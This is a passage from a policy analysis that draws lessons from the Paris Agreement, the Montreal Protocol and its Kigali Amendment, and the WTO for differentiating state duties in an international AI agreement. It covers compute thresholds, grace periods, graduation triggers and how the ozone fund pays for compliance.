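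Two years later, in Durban, governments decided to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". This reversed the Berlin Mandate, which had exempted developing countries before the Kyoto talks began. The Durban decision did not mention CBDR, but it placed the new agreement "under the Convention", and developing countries argued that the convention's principles therefore applied to it. A co-chair of the talks that followed recalls in the *2023 Guide to Paris Agreement* (2024) that positions hardened until compromise "seemed elusive".

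The United States and China, the two largest emitters, found the wording that resolved this disagreement. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced that the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025 and that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. They also said that the 2015 agreement should reflect CBDR and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances". The climate convention's parties used the phrase in a decision in Lima a month later, and it is now in Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement.

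The added phrase about national circumstances let each side claim what it needed. American negotiators could say that, because circumstances change, the 1992 lists no longer decided who owed what. Chinese negotiators could point out that the old principle was still there in full. An equivalent phrase for AI would probably also come from Washington and Beijing, and the two governments would probably interpret it differently.

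### What became common and what still differs

Each party's pledge is called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The agreement sets one procedure for all parties but lets each decide most of what it pledges.

| Subject | Same for every party | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Each must file one every five years | The content |
| Type of target | Nothing | Developed countries "should" make economy-wide cuts, and others are "encouraged" to move towards such targets |
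| Progression | Each pledge "will" go beyond the last | Each party judges its own progress |
| Reporting | Emissions and progress, normally every two years | Detail and timing, for developing countries that need flexibility |
| Finance | Nothing | Developed countries must provide it, and others may |
| Consequences | One committee, with no power to punish | The committee considers each party's capabilities |

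In the Paris Agreement, "shall" creates a legal duty, while "should" expresses an expectation. The last draft of Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by setting economy-wide targets. American officials noticed the wording in the final hours. A binding target would probably have needed the consent of the Senate, which had already made Kyoto impossible to ratify. The secretariat read out a change to "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the text.

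Each party must file a pledge and take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it, but does not have to reach its target. Rajamani describes these duties as binding obligations of conduct in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*. If a country pledges a 30 per cent cut, introduces a serious carbon tax and achieves 20 per cent, it has missed its target without breaking the treaty. It would have broken the treaty if it had filed the pledge and then done nothing.

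The International Court of Justice narrowed this freedom somewhat in its 2025 opinion. It held that a party does not have complete discretion over its pledge, which must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the agreement's temperature goal. That goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court did not say how large an adequate contribution is.

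Every five years the parties also hold a *global stocktake*, which compares their combined progress with the goal. The first ended in Dubai in 2023. The stocktake assesses the parties as a group, so it can show that their total effort is too small but not which countries' pledges are responsible. Each government is supposed to take the result into account when it writes its next pledge.

Article 13 replaced the separate reporting systems for Annex I and non-Annex I parties with a single system. Developing countries that need flexibility "in the light of their capacities" can use it, and the detailed rules of 2018 specify where it applies. For example, these countries can report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven. A country must identify each flexibility it uses, explain what capacity it lacks, and estimate when it will improve. It decides for itself whether it needs the flexibility,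 and the experts who review its report may not question that decision. The least developed countries and small island states can report at their discretion.

This flexibility clause is better drafted than the convention's "to the extent its capacities permit", because a government has to give its reasons in public and name a date. It still depends on the government's honesty. In an AI agreement, that would be acceptable for a country with a few small data centres. But a trailing state that can train frontier models could use the same clause to leave its largest training runs out of a report, so the flexibility would need a size limit.

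### Results to 2026

The Paris Agreement has succeeded in getting states to take part, though slowly. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but about 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline, according to Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, and only 64 parties had filed by the end of that September. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had filed, more than four-fifths of the total, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate conference.

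The pledges themselves are much less impressive. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments promise with what the temperature goal requires. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the October 2026 edition found that the new pledges, if fully carried out, would lower global emissions in 2035 to 11–15 per cent below their 2025 level. Returning warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after temporarily exceeding it, would take a cut of 45 per cent. Even staying below 2°C would take a cut of 24 per cent, according to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

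The UN climate secretariat separately calculated a smaller cut. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the pledges of 154 countries, which produce 71 per cent of global emissions, add up to a cut of 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also meet the targets they made conditional, typically on outside support. Most of the difference from UNEP's range seems to come from the baseline. The secretariat measures from 2019, when emissions were lower, and a cut of 11–15 per cent from 2025 levels is only about 7–11 per cent from 2019 levels.

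UNEP's projections of warming by 2100 have moved as follows:

| Edition | If governments carry out their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The first two rows come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), which cautioned that part of the improvement between them came from changes in method. The 2026 figures come from Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). UNEP blamed the worse outlook for pledges on the American withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026).

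Defenders of Paris can point out that some projections before 2015 exceeded 4°C, while Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies. Cheap solar and wind power account for some of that large improvement, and nobody can say with confidence how much to credit to the agreement. But the update, by a group of independent analysts, found that collective action had "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". It projects 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. That is only 0.1°C lower than under current policies, which suggests that governments mostly promise what they already expect to do.

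China is the best case for the method and also shows its limits. In 2014 it promised only that its emissions would peak, but in 2025 it promised to cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035. Article 4.4 encourages developing countries to adopt economy-wide reduction targets like this one, and China did so without anyone moving it between lists. But the pledge does not specify the level of the peak, and a state that chooses its own measure in this way can make its promise easier to keep by emitting more first. If emissions peak at 100 units, a 10 per cent cut leaves 90, but if they peak at 106, the same cut leaves about 95.

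The American record shows that when one president makes a commitment alone, the next can end it the same way. Obama was able to join the agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote because of the word "should". Donald Trump took the country out in November 2020, and Joe Biden brought it back three months later. In December 2024 Biden's government pledged to cut emissions by 61–66 per cent below 2005 levels by 2035. Trump returned to office the next month and ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The United States is also due to leave the climate convention in 2027.

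### Differentiation at COP30 and COP31

The last two annual climate conferences left the rules on differentiation as they were. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, governments split over a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels and left it out of the final decision. The same dispute dominated COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" in the final hours. Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), and report that many developing countries were willing to accept the text. They write for Third World Network, which generally supports developing countries' positions.

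The UNFCCC's draft of 16 November shows how much governments still disagree about the principle, since it included language for both sides. One paragraph acknowledged developed countries' "historical responsibility", a phrase that had appeared in only one earlier decision. The next recognised that capabilities and responsibility "are evolving" and welcomed larger voluntary contributions from more countries. The conference adopted no pact, so neither statement has any official standing.

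A less prominent dispute in Antalya is more useful to someone drafting an AI agreement. The EU, the UK and other developed countries wanted future pledges to be quantifiable and comparable, as did the small island states and the least developed countries. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reports that China, speaking for the Like-minded Developing Countries bloc, replied that comparing pledges would be "intrusive". China also said that the International Court of Justice's opinion went far beyond the Paris Agreement. Egypt called the writing of pledges a "national sovereignty matter" and argued that judging them against 1.5°C would first require working out each country's fair share. The parties postponed the subject to their next session.

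Governments also failed to renew a programme of talks on cutting emissions. The obstacle, according to Chatterjee (2026) in *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*, was a paragraph linking the programme to the stocktake. The paragraph only asked governments to exchange views while taking the stocktake into account "as appropriate", but Russia and the Arab Group rejected it as too prescriptive. After eleven years, governments could not agree to make their pledges comparable or to discuss them in light of the stocktake. Drafters who plan to tighten loose AI pledges later can expect the same resistance from states that joined because the pledges were loose.

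### AI pledges so far

Similar pledges already exist for AI, though mostly from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. As with China's emissions peak, whoever makes the promise sets the level. The Seoul commitments also have no equivalent of the progression rule or the stocktake.

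Two declarations from 2026 are similar. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six American companies made voluntary commitments in September. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Shared deadlines and outside auditors make the accord firmer than the Seoul text, but every signatory comes from the leading state.

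The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is unrelated to the climate agreement, followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web, it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Suppose governments turned these efforts into a Paris-style treaty. China could join without losing face, because nobody would have ranked it below the United States or set a limit on its AI development. It could pledge that its developers will register their public chatbots with the authorities and label AI-generated content, both of which Chinese law already requires. The United States could pledge that its companies will hire auditors, which they have already agreed to do. These would be respectable pledges, but neither would prevent a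 dangerous training run.

Such a treaty would answer part of the containment charge very well. A state that writes its own duties can hardly complain that others wrote them to hold it back, and Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping would have little basis. States far from the frontier would gain less, because they would still lack chips and money, and the leading states would decide how much to restrain themselves.

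### Revision every five years

Supporters of the Paris Agreement expected the first pledges to be too weak. They relied on governments to report, compare their efforts, see costs fall, and promise more in the next round. This is a reasonable bet for climate change because one failed round does limited damage. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. That harm is serious but gradual, and later governments might reverse some of it by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

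AI would change far more over a five-year round, and pledges would end up describing systems that developers had long since replaced. At the growth rate that Stanford HAI reports, world computing capacity would be about 390 times larger by the end of the round. It would grow eightfold in just the 21 months by which many governments missed the 2025 deadline.

Shortening the round to six months would help with outdated pledges, but much of the delay under Paris came from governments that filed late or blocked closer comparison, and more frequent deadlines would not make them more willing to cooperate. Frequent revision also works only if there is time to correct a weak pledge. Where other states cannot make up for one state's shortfall, the next round may come too late. **Self-chosen pledges therefore cannot set the limit on dangerous training.** They suit rules on jobs, consumer protection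 and everyday misuse much better, because countries can learn from one another's attempts in those areas.

### Reporting without a limit

Even if the pledges turn out to be empty, one could still argue that the reporting half of Paris is worth copying. A state that promises almost nothing under the Paris Agreement still has to publish an emissions inventory. This was a real change for China, which issued its first official inventory under the convention in 2004, with figures for 1994. Under Article 13, China reports every two years in the same format as Germany, and foreign experts review the result.

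The equivalent for AI would be a duty on every party to report its large data centres, its largest training runs and any serious incidents. The leading state would have the most to disclose. Other governments could then see how close a rival was to the frontier, instead of assuming the worst and racing because of it. They would also need to know what developers are doing now to set a sensible limit later. States would accept the reporting duty more easily if it came before the limit.

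States' reports on AI would be harder to verify than their reports on emissions. Researchers can check an emissions inventory against fuel sales and satellite measurements, but a training run may look from outside like any other use of a data centre. Governments also treat some AI work as a military secret. Reports that nobody could check might be worse than none, because a false one might lead a cautious state to relax. A reporting duty therefore needs inspection rights from the start, at least for the largest sites.

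Slow reporting would be a problem too. Governments agreed on common reporting in 2015, settled the detailed rules in 2018, and made the first reports due at the end of 2024. Nearly two years later, the Antalya draft still included language encouraging some parties to submit theirs. An AI treaty could avoid most of this delay by including a short reporting form in an annex. The first reports could then be due within months of the treaty's entry into force, and the parties could debate improvements afterwards.

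## Using thresholds, grace periods and graduation

A treaty can also sort states by a numerical threshold, giving countries below it a lighter duty until a date fixed in the text. Governments used this method in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It will appeal to anyone who has watched the climate annexes stay fixed, but it is harder to apply to AI because the field moves so quickly. Ten years was a reasonable delay for refrigerators, but even twelve months is several times longer than the gap between the leading AI developers and their closest followers.

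### Ten years' delay under the Montreal Protocol

The protocol's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Article 5 gave developing countries more time to give them up, in four steps:

1. A developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person per year.
2. It could then put off each control measure by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs".
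3. During the delay, under the original wording in UNEP's *Article 5*, its consumption could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person.
4. After the delay it went through the same stages as everyone else: a freeze, then cuts, then a complete phase-out.

A country above the limit when it joined could qualify later if its consumption fell. The amended text allowed this only until 1 January 1999.

Industrialised states froze their CFC consumption in July 1989, cut it by 75 per cent by January 1994 and ended it in January 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries froze theirs in July 1999, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and ended it in 2010. Developing countries had ten more years to freeze consumption but fourteen more to end it, because in 1992 the parties moved the industrialised states' final date from 2000 to 1996 and left the developing countries' date unchanged.

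This is graduation without a vote. Kazakhstan spent more than a decade trying to get a Kyoto target, and China could never have received one against its will. Under Montreal the heavier duty arrived on a date that every developing country had accepted when it joined, and a country that wanted to keep the lighter one would have needed the other parties to change the text. The Multilateral Fund paid for much of the switch, which made the date easier to accept. (Some illegal production of CFC-11 went on after 2010.)

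The parties decided at their meetings which countries counted as developing, and the threshold applied only to those countries. Measuring consumption per person favoured populous countries. At 0.3 kilograms per person, a country of a billion people would consume 300,000 tonnes a year.

The delay did only moderate extra harm to everyone else, because ozone damage adds up across countries and the industrialised states were making the large cuts first. It also made the duty easier to carry out. Companies in the industrialised states spent those ten years developing substitutes, so the countries that came later could switch to products that had already been tested.

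### Staggered dates in the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the protocol's parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs on three timetables, which appear in UNEP's *Annex F*:

| | Industrialised states | Developing states, Group 1 | Developing states, Group 2 |
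|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| 10 per cent cut | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 85 per cent in 2036 | 80 per cent in 2045 | 85 per cent in 2047 |

A few former Soviet states take their first steps slightly later than other industrialised countries. China is in Group 1, while Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies, according to UNEP. The ozone negotiators had once used a threshold, but for Group 2 they went back to naming countries rather than applying any measured quantity. Qatar, for example, is far richer per person than China but has a later deadline.

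Group 2's timetable also leaves most of the effort to the end. Its members must cut only 30 per cent by 2042, and then have five years to reach 85 per cent. The freeze could also slip, because in the Kigali decision, which UNEP reproduces, the parties asked for a technology review before 2028 to consider delaying it by two years.

Setting baseline years in the future also gave every developing country a reason to consume more HFCs in those years, because it knew in 2016 that they would determine its later allowance. An AI agreement that based allowances on computing capacity in some future year would encourage a rush to buy chips.

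The treatment of late joiners is worth copying. Nepal joined in 2025, after its freeze date, and got no extra time, according to *Looking back on 2025*, a review from the International Institute of Refrigeration. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia joined the same year and kept Group 2's ordinary dates. Because the dates are fixed regardless of when a state joins, a government gains nothing by staying out for a few years.

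UNEP projects that the Kigali timetable, even with its delays, will prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. But a long delay may not benefit the countries that receive it. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* that a faster schedule would cost both developing and industrialised countries less.

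### Self-declared status at the World Trade Organization

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements do not define a developing country, so members declare their own status, as Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment*. A member that declares itself developing can claim "special and differential treatment", which includes longer transition periods, smaller commitments in negotiations and help with building capacity. About 150 provisions grant such treatment, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*.

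China declared itself a developing country when it joined the WTO. Fortune's headline, *China to stop claiming special WTO benefits that rankled U.S* (2025), suggests that its claims to special benefits annoyed Washington. On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. The next day, a Chinese delegate to the WTO presented this as the commitment of "a major developing country", according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025). China thus kept calling itself a developing country, and its pledge did not affect its existing benefits.

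Self-declaration would be useless for frontier AI because the states that most need restraining could exempt themselves. China's decision is more encouraging, since it suggests that Beijing will accept full duties in a new agreement as long as nobody asks it to stop calling itself a developing country. The evidence is modest because a limit on frontier training would probably hurt China much more than trade concessions do. Still, drafters who sort states by a numerical threshold don't have to raise the question of China's status, and since 2025 they have had even less reason to.

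### Compute thresholds in the draft AI agreements

Published drafts of an international AI agreement mostly classify activities rather than countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found that they usually set a compute threshold for training and regulate any AI that exceeds it. The thresholds are generally lower than those in legislation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Some proposals count only the main training run, while the campaign group PauseAI also includes the number of parameters in the model.

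Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed an early version, a single worldwide compute cap, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. They borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

The most detailed draft is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone, and their limits are correspondingly strict:

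- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP are free of oversight.
- Developers may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must be in a declared facility within 120 days.

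The limits are the same for every party, rich or poor, with no grace periods. Exemptions depend on the activity, and the agreement's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The leading state would lose the most under such a low limit, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

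Yet a uniform threshold has unequal effects in other ways. It partly grandfathers existing developers, since those that trained a model above the ceiling before the agreement can keep running it, while a developer in Jakarta that has not trained one is barred from doing so. Anyone can download many of the older models, which reduces the inequality but does not remove it, because a state that depends on someone else's old model may not see itself as having an AI industry.

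The larger inequality is in who decides, because the draft's Executive Council begins with only the United States and China, each with a veto. A Pakistani university that wanted to train an Urdu language model with 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. An American company would need the same approval for the same run, but its own government would be on the council.

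China would have little cause to complain about this arrangement, because it would have the same limit and the same veto as the United States. Pakistan, whose foreign minister warned of gatekeeping, would have the same limit but no veto. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the agreement must change quickly and that no AI agreement works without the United States and China, though they allow the council to expand. But the draft gives states the same duties and different powers. This answers the containment charge for China, the one trailing state that could block the agreement, and strengthens it for nearly all the others.

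### How long a grace period could last

Some parties could still get a later start, as some did under the Montreal Protocol. Calculating what a delay would allow requires two numbers.

The research organisation METR tracks AI progress by measuring a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

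The other is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best model with downloadable weights. On 3 December 2026 the best such model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed American model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out.

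If a time horizon doubles every *d* months, then in a grace period of *g* months it grows by a factor of:

2^(*g* ÷ *d*)

With a grace period of *g* = 12 and a doubling time of *d* = 3.6, the time horizon doubles about 3.3 times, which is a tenfold increase. The grace period is also about four times as long as the lag.

Suppose the leading state stops on the first day of the agreement and a state three months behind does not. The follower needs three months to reach the point where the leader stopped, and continues past it for the rest of the period. Its time horizon ends up at 2^((*g* − 3) ÷ *d*) times the leader's.

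| Grace period | Growth in the follower's time horizon | Follower's horizon compared with the stopped leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 0.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | Equal |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5.7 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 57 times |

After a year, a leader stopped at 27 hours would face a rival at about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year grace period would allow 33 doublings, a factor of about ten billion, but the extrapolation is meaningless over that long a period.

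These figures are rough. A follower might slow down once the leaders stopped, because it could no longer learn from their newest models, or speed up if the leaders' engineers and chips moved to it. The lag also depends on what is measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months using METR's data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking ability, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Downloadable models are also an imperfect measure of China's progress, since Chinese developers may have better models that they have not released. Raschka notes that American developers may too. But even with a seven-month lag, a follower with a twelve-month grace period would finish at about 2.6 times the leader's level.

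The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimate of the lag. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the doubling time while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and it always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change in either direction would make the tenfold growth between 8 and 13 times instead.

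The trend itself has changed much more than that. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). A drafter who relied on that estimate would have expected them to grow 3.3 times during a twelve-month grace period. At today's rate, that growth takes only about six months. A grace period set in months can therefore become far more generous than its drafters intended, even if its text stays the same.

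A grace period must be shorter than three months to restrain a state that is three months behind. Even then, its purpose is hard to see, since it only lets a state exceed the common ceiling for a time. That permission is useful only to states that can reach the ceiling during the delay, and those states should not have it.

A poor country could still have two years to set up a national AI office or begin filing routine reports, because those duties lie outside the common floor.

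Preparation time can undermine the limit even when every state gets the same amount. Scher and colleagues give all parties 120 days to declare their chips. That is practical, but it is longer than Kimi's lag and slightly longer than one doubling. During those four months, the training ban would be in force, but inspectors would not yet know where all the chips were.

The delay between signature and entry into force also matters. The Montreal Protocol took less than sixteen months to enter into force, which was quick for a treaty. At the current rate, AI time horizons would grow almost twentyfold in that period, so the states with frontier developers would have to apply the limit provisionally from the day they signed.

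### What should move a state to heavier duties

For the duties that can differ, the text needs a trigger for graduation. It could use a date, the computing capacity a state holds, or the measured ability of its models.

A grace period with a fixed end date requires no measurement, and nobody can dispute that the date has arrived. Governments can still argue over whether it should apply, for example when deciding on the possible two-year extension for Kigali's Group 2. The bigger weakness is that a fixed date doesn't reflect changes in a state's capabilities during the grace period. A state that builds a frontier laboratory in the first year of a three-year grace period keeps the lighter duties for two years longer than it should.

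Computing capacity tracks the relevant change much better. Each party would keep a register of its chips, and inspectors would check it. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires parties to list the type, number and location of their chips and update the register every 90 days. They think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find centres of around 10,000. Finding smaller ones would require help from the host government, which has a reason to undercount. States would also argue over how to convert one type of chip into another, and over who should count chips that a company from one country rents in another.

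A threshold based on computing also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To stay equally strict, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and to about 1.2 × 10²² after four. That is close to the 10²² FLOP at which oversight begins in the draft, a level chosen because hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s can do roughly that much computation in a week at full speed.

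States far from the frontier would want an assurance that the ceiling won't gradually fall. Scher and colleagues try to avoid the problem by also banning research that would make training more efficient. If the ban worked, the ceiling could stay where it was, but the ban would be intrusive and hard to check, since research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. A drafter who leaves out the ban should at least write the expected reductions in the ceiling into the text, so that governments can see what they are accepting before they join.

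Measured ability is the most attractive trigger in principle, because ability is what makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues would have preferred it for their training limit, but they rejected it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a limit that takes effect afterwards is too late. The timing matters less for graduation, because a state could take on extra reporting or a larger share of the costs after one of its models passed a capability test.

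It would be hard to get a test result that everyone accepts. An outside body would have to run the tests, and it would need access that developers are reluctant to give. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it see a great deal but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. A Chinese company would have at least as good a reason to withhold such evidence from a body with American members, as would an American company from a body with Chinese members. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a government facing heavier duties would probably demand to see the evidence.

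Experts can dispute the scores as well. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the trigger were 24 hours, a model measured at 24 hours might really be as low as 10 or as high as 55. A factor of 2.3 corresponds to more than four months of progress, which is longer than the gap Raschka measured.

Tenfold rises in time horizon are not all equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The lag also depends on the test, and is about twice as long in hacking as in Raschka's general index. A state that wanted to delay graduation would ask for the test on which its models did worst, and could have its developers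 hold back their best model until afterwards.

Computing capacity is therefore the best of the three as the main trigger, with a fixed date as a backup so that a state that hides its chips cannot keep the lighter duties forever. A state could be required to graduate when it crosses the computing threshold or when the date arrives, whichever comes first. Capability tests would be more useful for deciding how to revise the computing threshold than for deciding which government has crossed it.

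### Limits that arrive as a state catches up

Even a threshold worded the same for every state revives the charge of containment, because it starts to bind a trailing state just as that state catches up. If heavier duties began at 100,000 H100-equivalents, a government that had spent ten years reaching that number would then face inspections and new costs.

Montreal largely avoided the problem because industrialised countries acted first. They had already ended almost all of their CFC consumption when developing countries had to freeze theirs in July 1999, so nobody could plausibly call the freeze a way of keeping CFCs for the rich. An AI threshold would have the same advantage only if the leaders had visibly complied with it first. A ceiling somewhat below the leader's present level would meet this condition, because the leader would have to train smaller models than before, whereas a ceiling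 at its present level would take away nothing it already has.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have, because it forced naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The treaty is a less encouraging precedent for unequal limits. It allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleships for every three allowed to Japan. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Japan was a capable power not far behind the leaders, so its case is closer to China's than anything in the climate regime. It suggests that a state that trails the leaders but can build frontier AI might accept large reductions more easily than a permanent lower rank.

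A drafter can also reward states for crossing the threshold. A state that crossed it could gain a permanent seat on the body that sets the limits and the right to send its own experts on inspections in the United States and China. Graduation would then bring authority as well as extra duties, and a government could present it at home as a promotion. The current members would have to share their power with each new member, which they may dislike more than any limit on computing.

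## Paying for participation: finance and technology

Treaty drafters can offer states money and technology, as well as authority, in return for taking on duties. Climate differentiation depends on this exchange, in which poorer states accept obligations and richer ones pay part of the cost. Under the ozone treaty, a fund run jointly by donors and recipients covers defined costs. The climate treaties promise large round sums, and governments still dispute what those sums mean. AI poses a problem that hardly arose under the ozone treaty, because some of the most valuable things a leading state could share would increase the danger.

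### How the ozone fund works

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They used few CFCs per person, the substitutes cost more, and industrialised countries had done most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" that developing countries incur in complying. This money must come on top of other aid.

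Because the costs must be "agreed", a committee decides which ones count. Under its rules for HFCs, as summarised by the Multilateral Fund (2025), a factory that uses HFCs can claim for new equipment, patents, safety measures and, for a limited time, higher running costs. A factory that makes them can also claim for lost profits and for compensating workers it lays off. A refrigerator maker that uses 50 tonnes of HFCs a year can normally get up to $688,000, based on a ceiling of $13.76 per kilogram. Capacity added after a cut-off date (January 2020 for China's group, January 2024 for India's) is not eligible, which removes the incentive to build a factory just to be paid for closing it.

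Countries that use very little get fixed sums, starting at $135,000. In return, they must promise to reach the first 10 per cent cut without asking for more money, and report on each instalment before receiving the next.

The committee has seven developed and seven developing countries, according to the Multilateral Fund. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the terms or spend the money alone. *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls the equal voting "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". In 2025 the United States held one of the donors' seats and China held one of the recipients'.

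Developed countries owe the Multilateral Fund contributions based on the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget, and the parties refill the fund every three years. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports a total of $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, or about $425,000 per project.

The fund's budget has shrunk. For 2024–2026, UNEP records a budget of $965 million, of which about $526 million was new contributions. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of it is new. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers roughly 40 to 55 per cent of it. The remaining $335 million of the budget was carried over from earlier years, which suggests that slow spending is also a problem. The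 committee took from 2017 to December 2024 to agree on its cost rules for HFCs.

The protocol also lets a developing country notify the secretariat if it cannot comply because promised support has not arrived. The parties then decide what to do, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they have decided. This is safer than the link between funding and obligations in Article 4.7 of the climate convention, because the country's duty stays in force and only enforcement is delayed. An AI agreement could use the same procedure for a late report or an understaffed inspectorate.

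### The $100 billion promise

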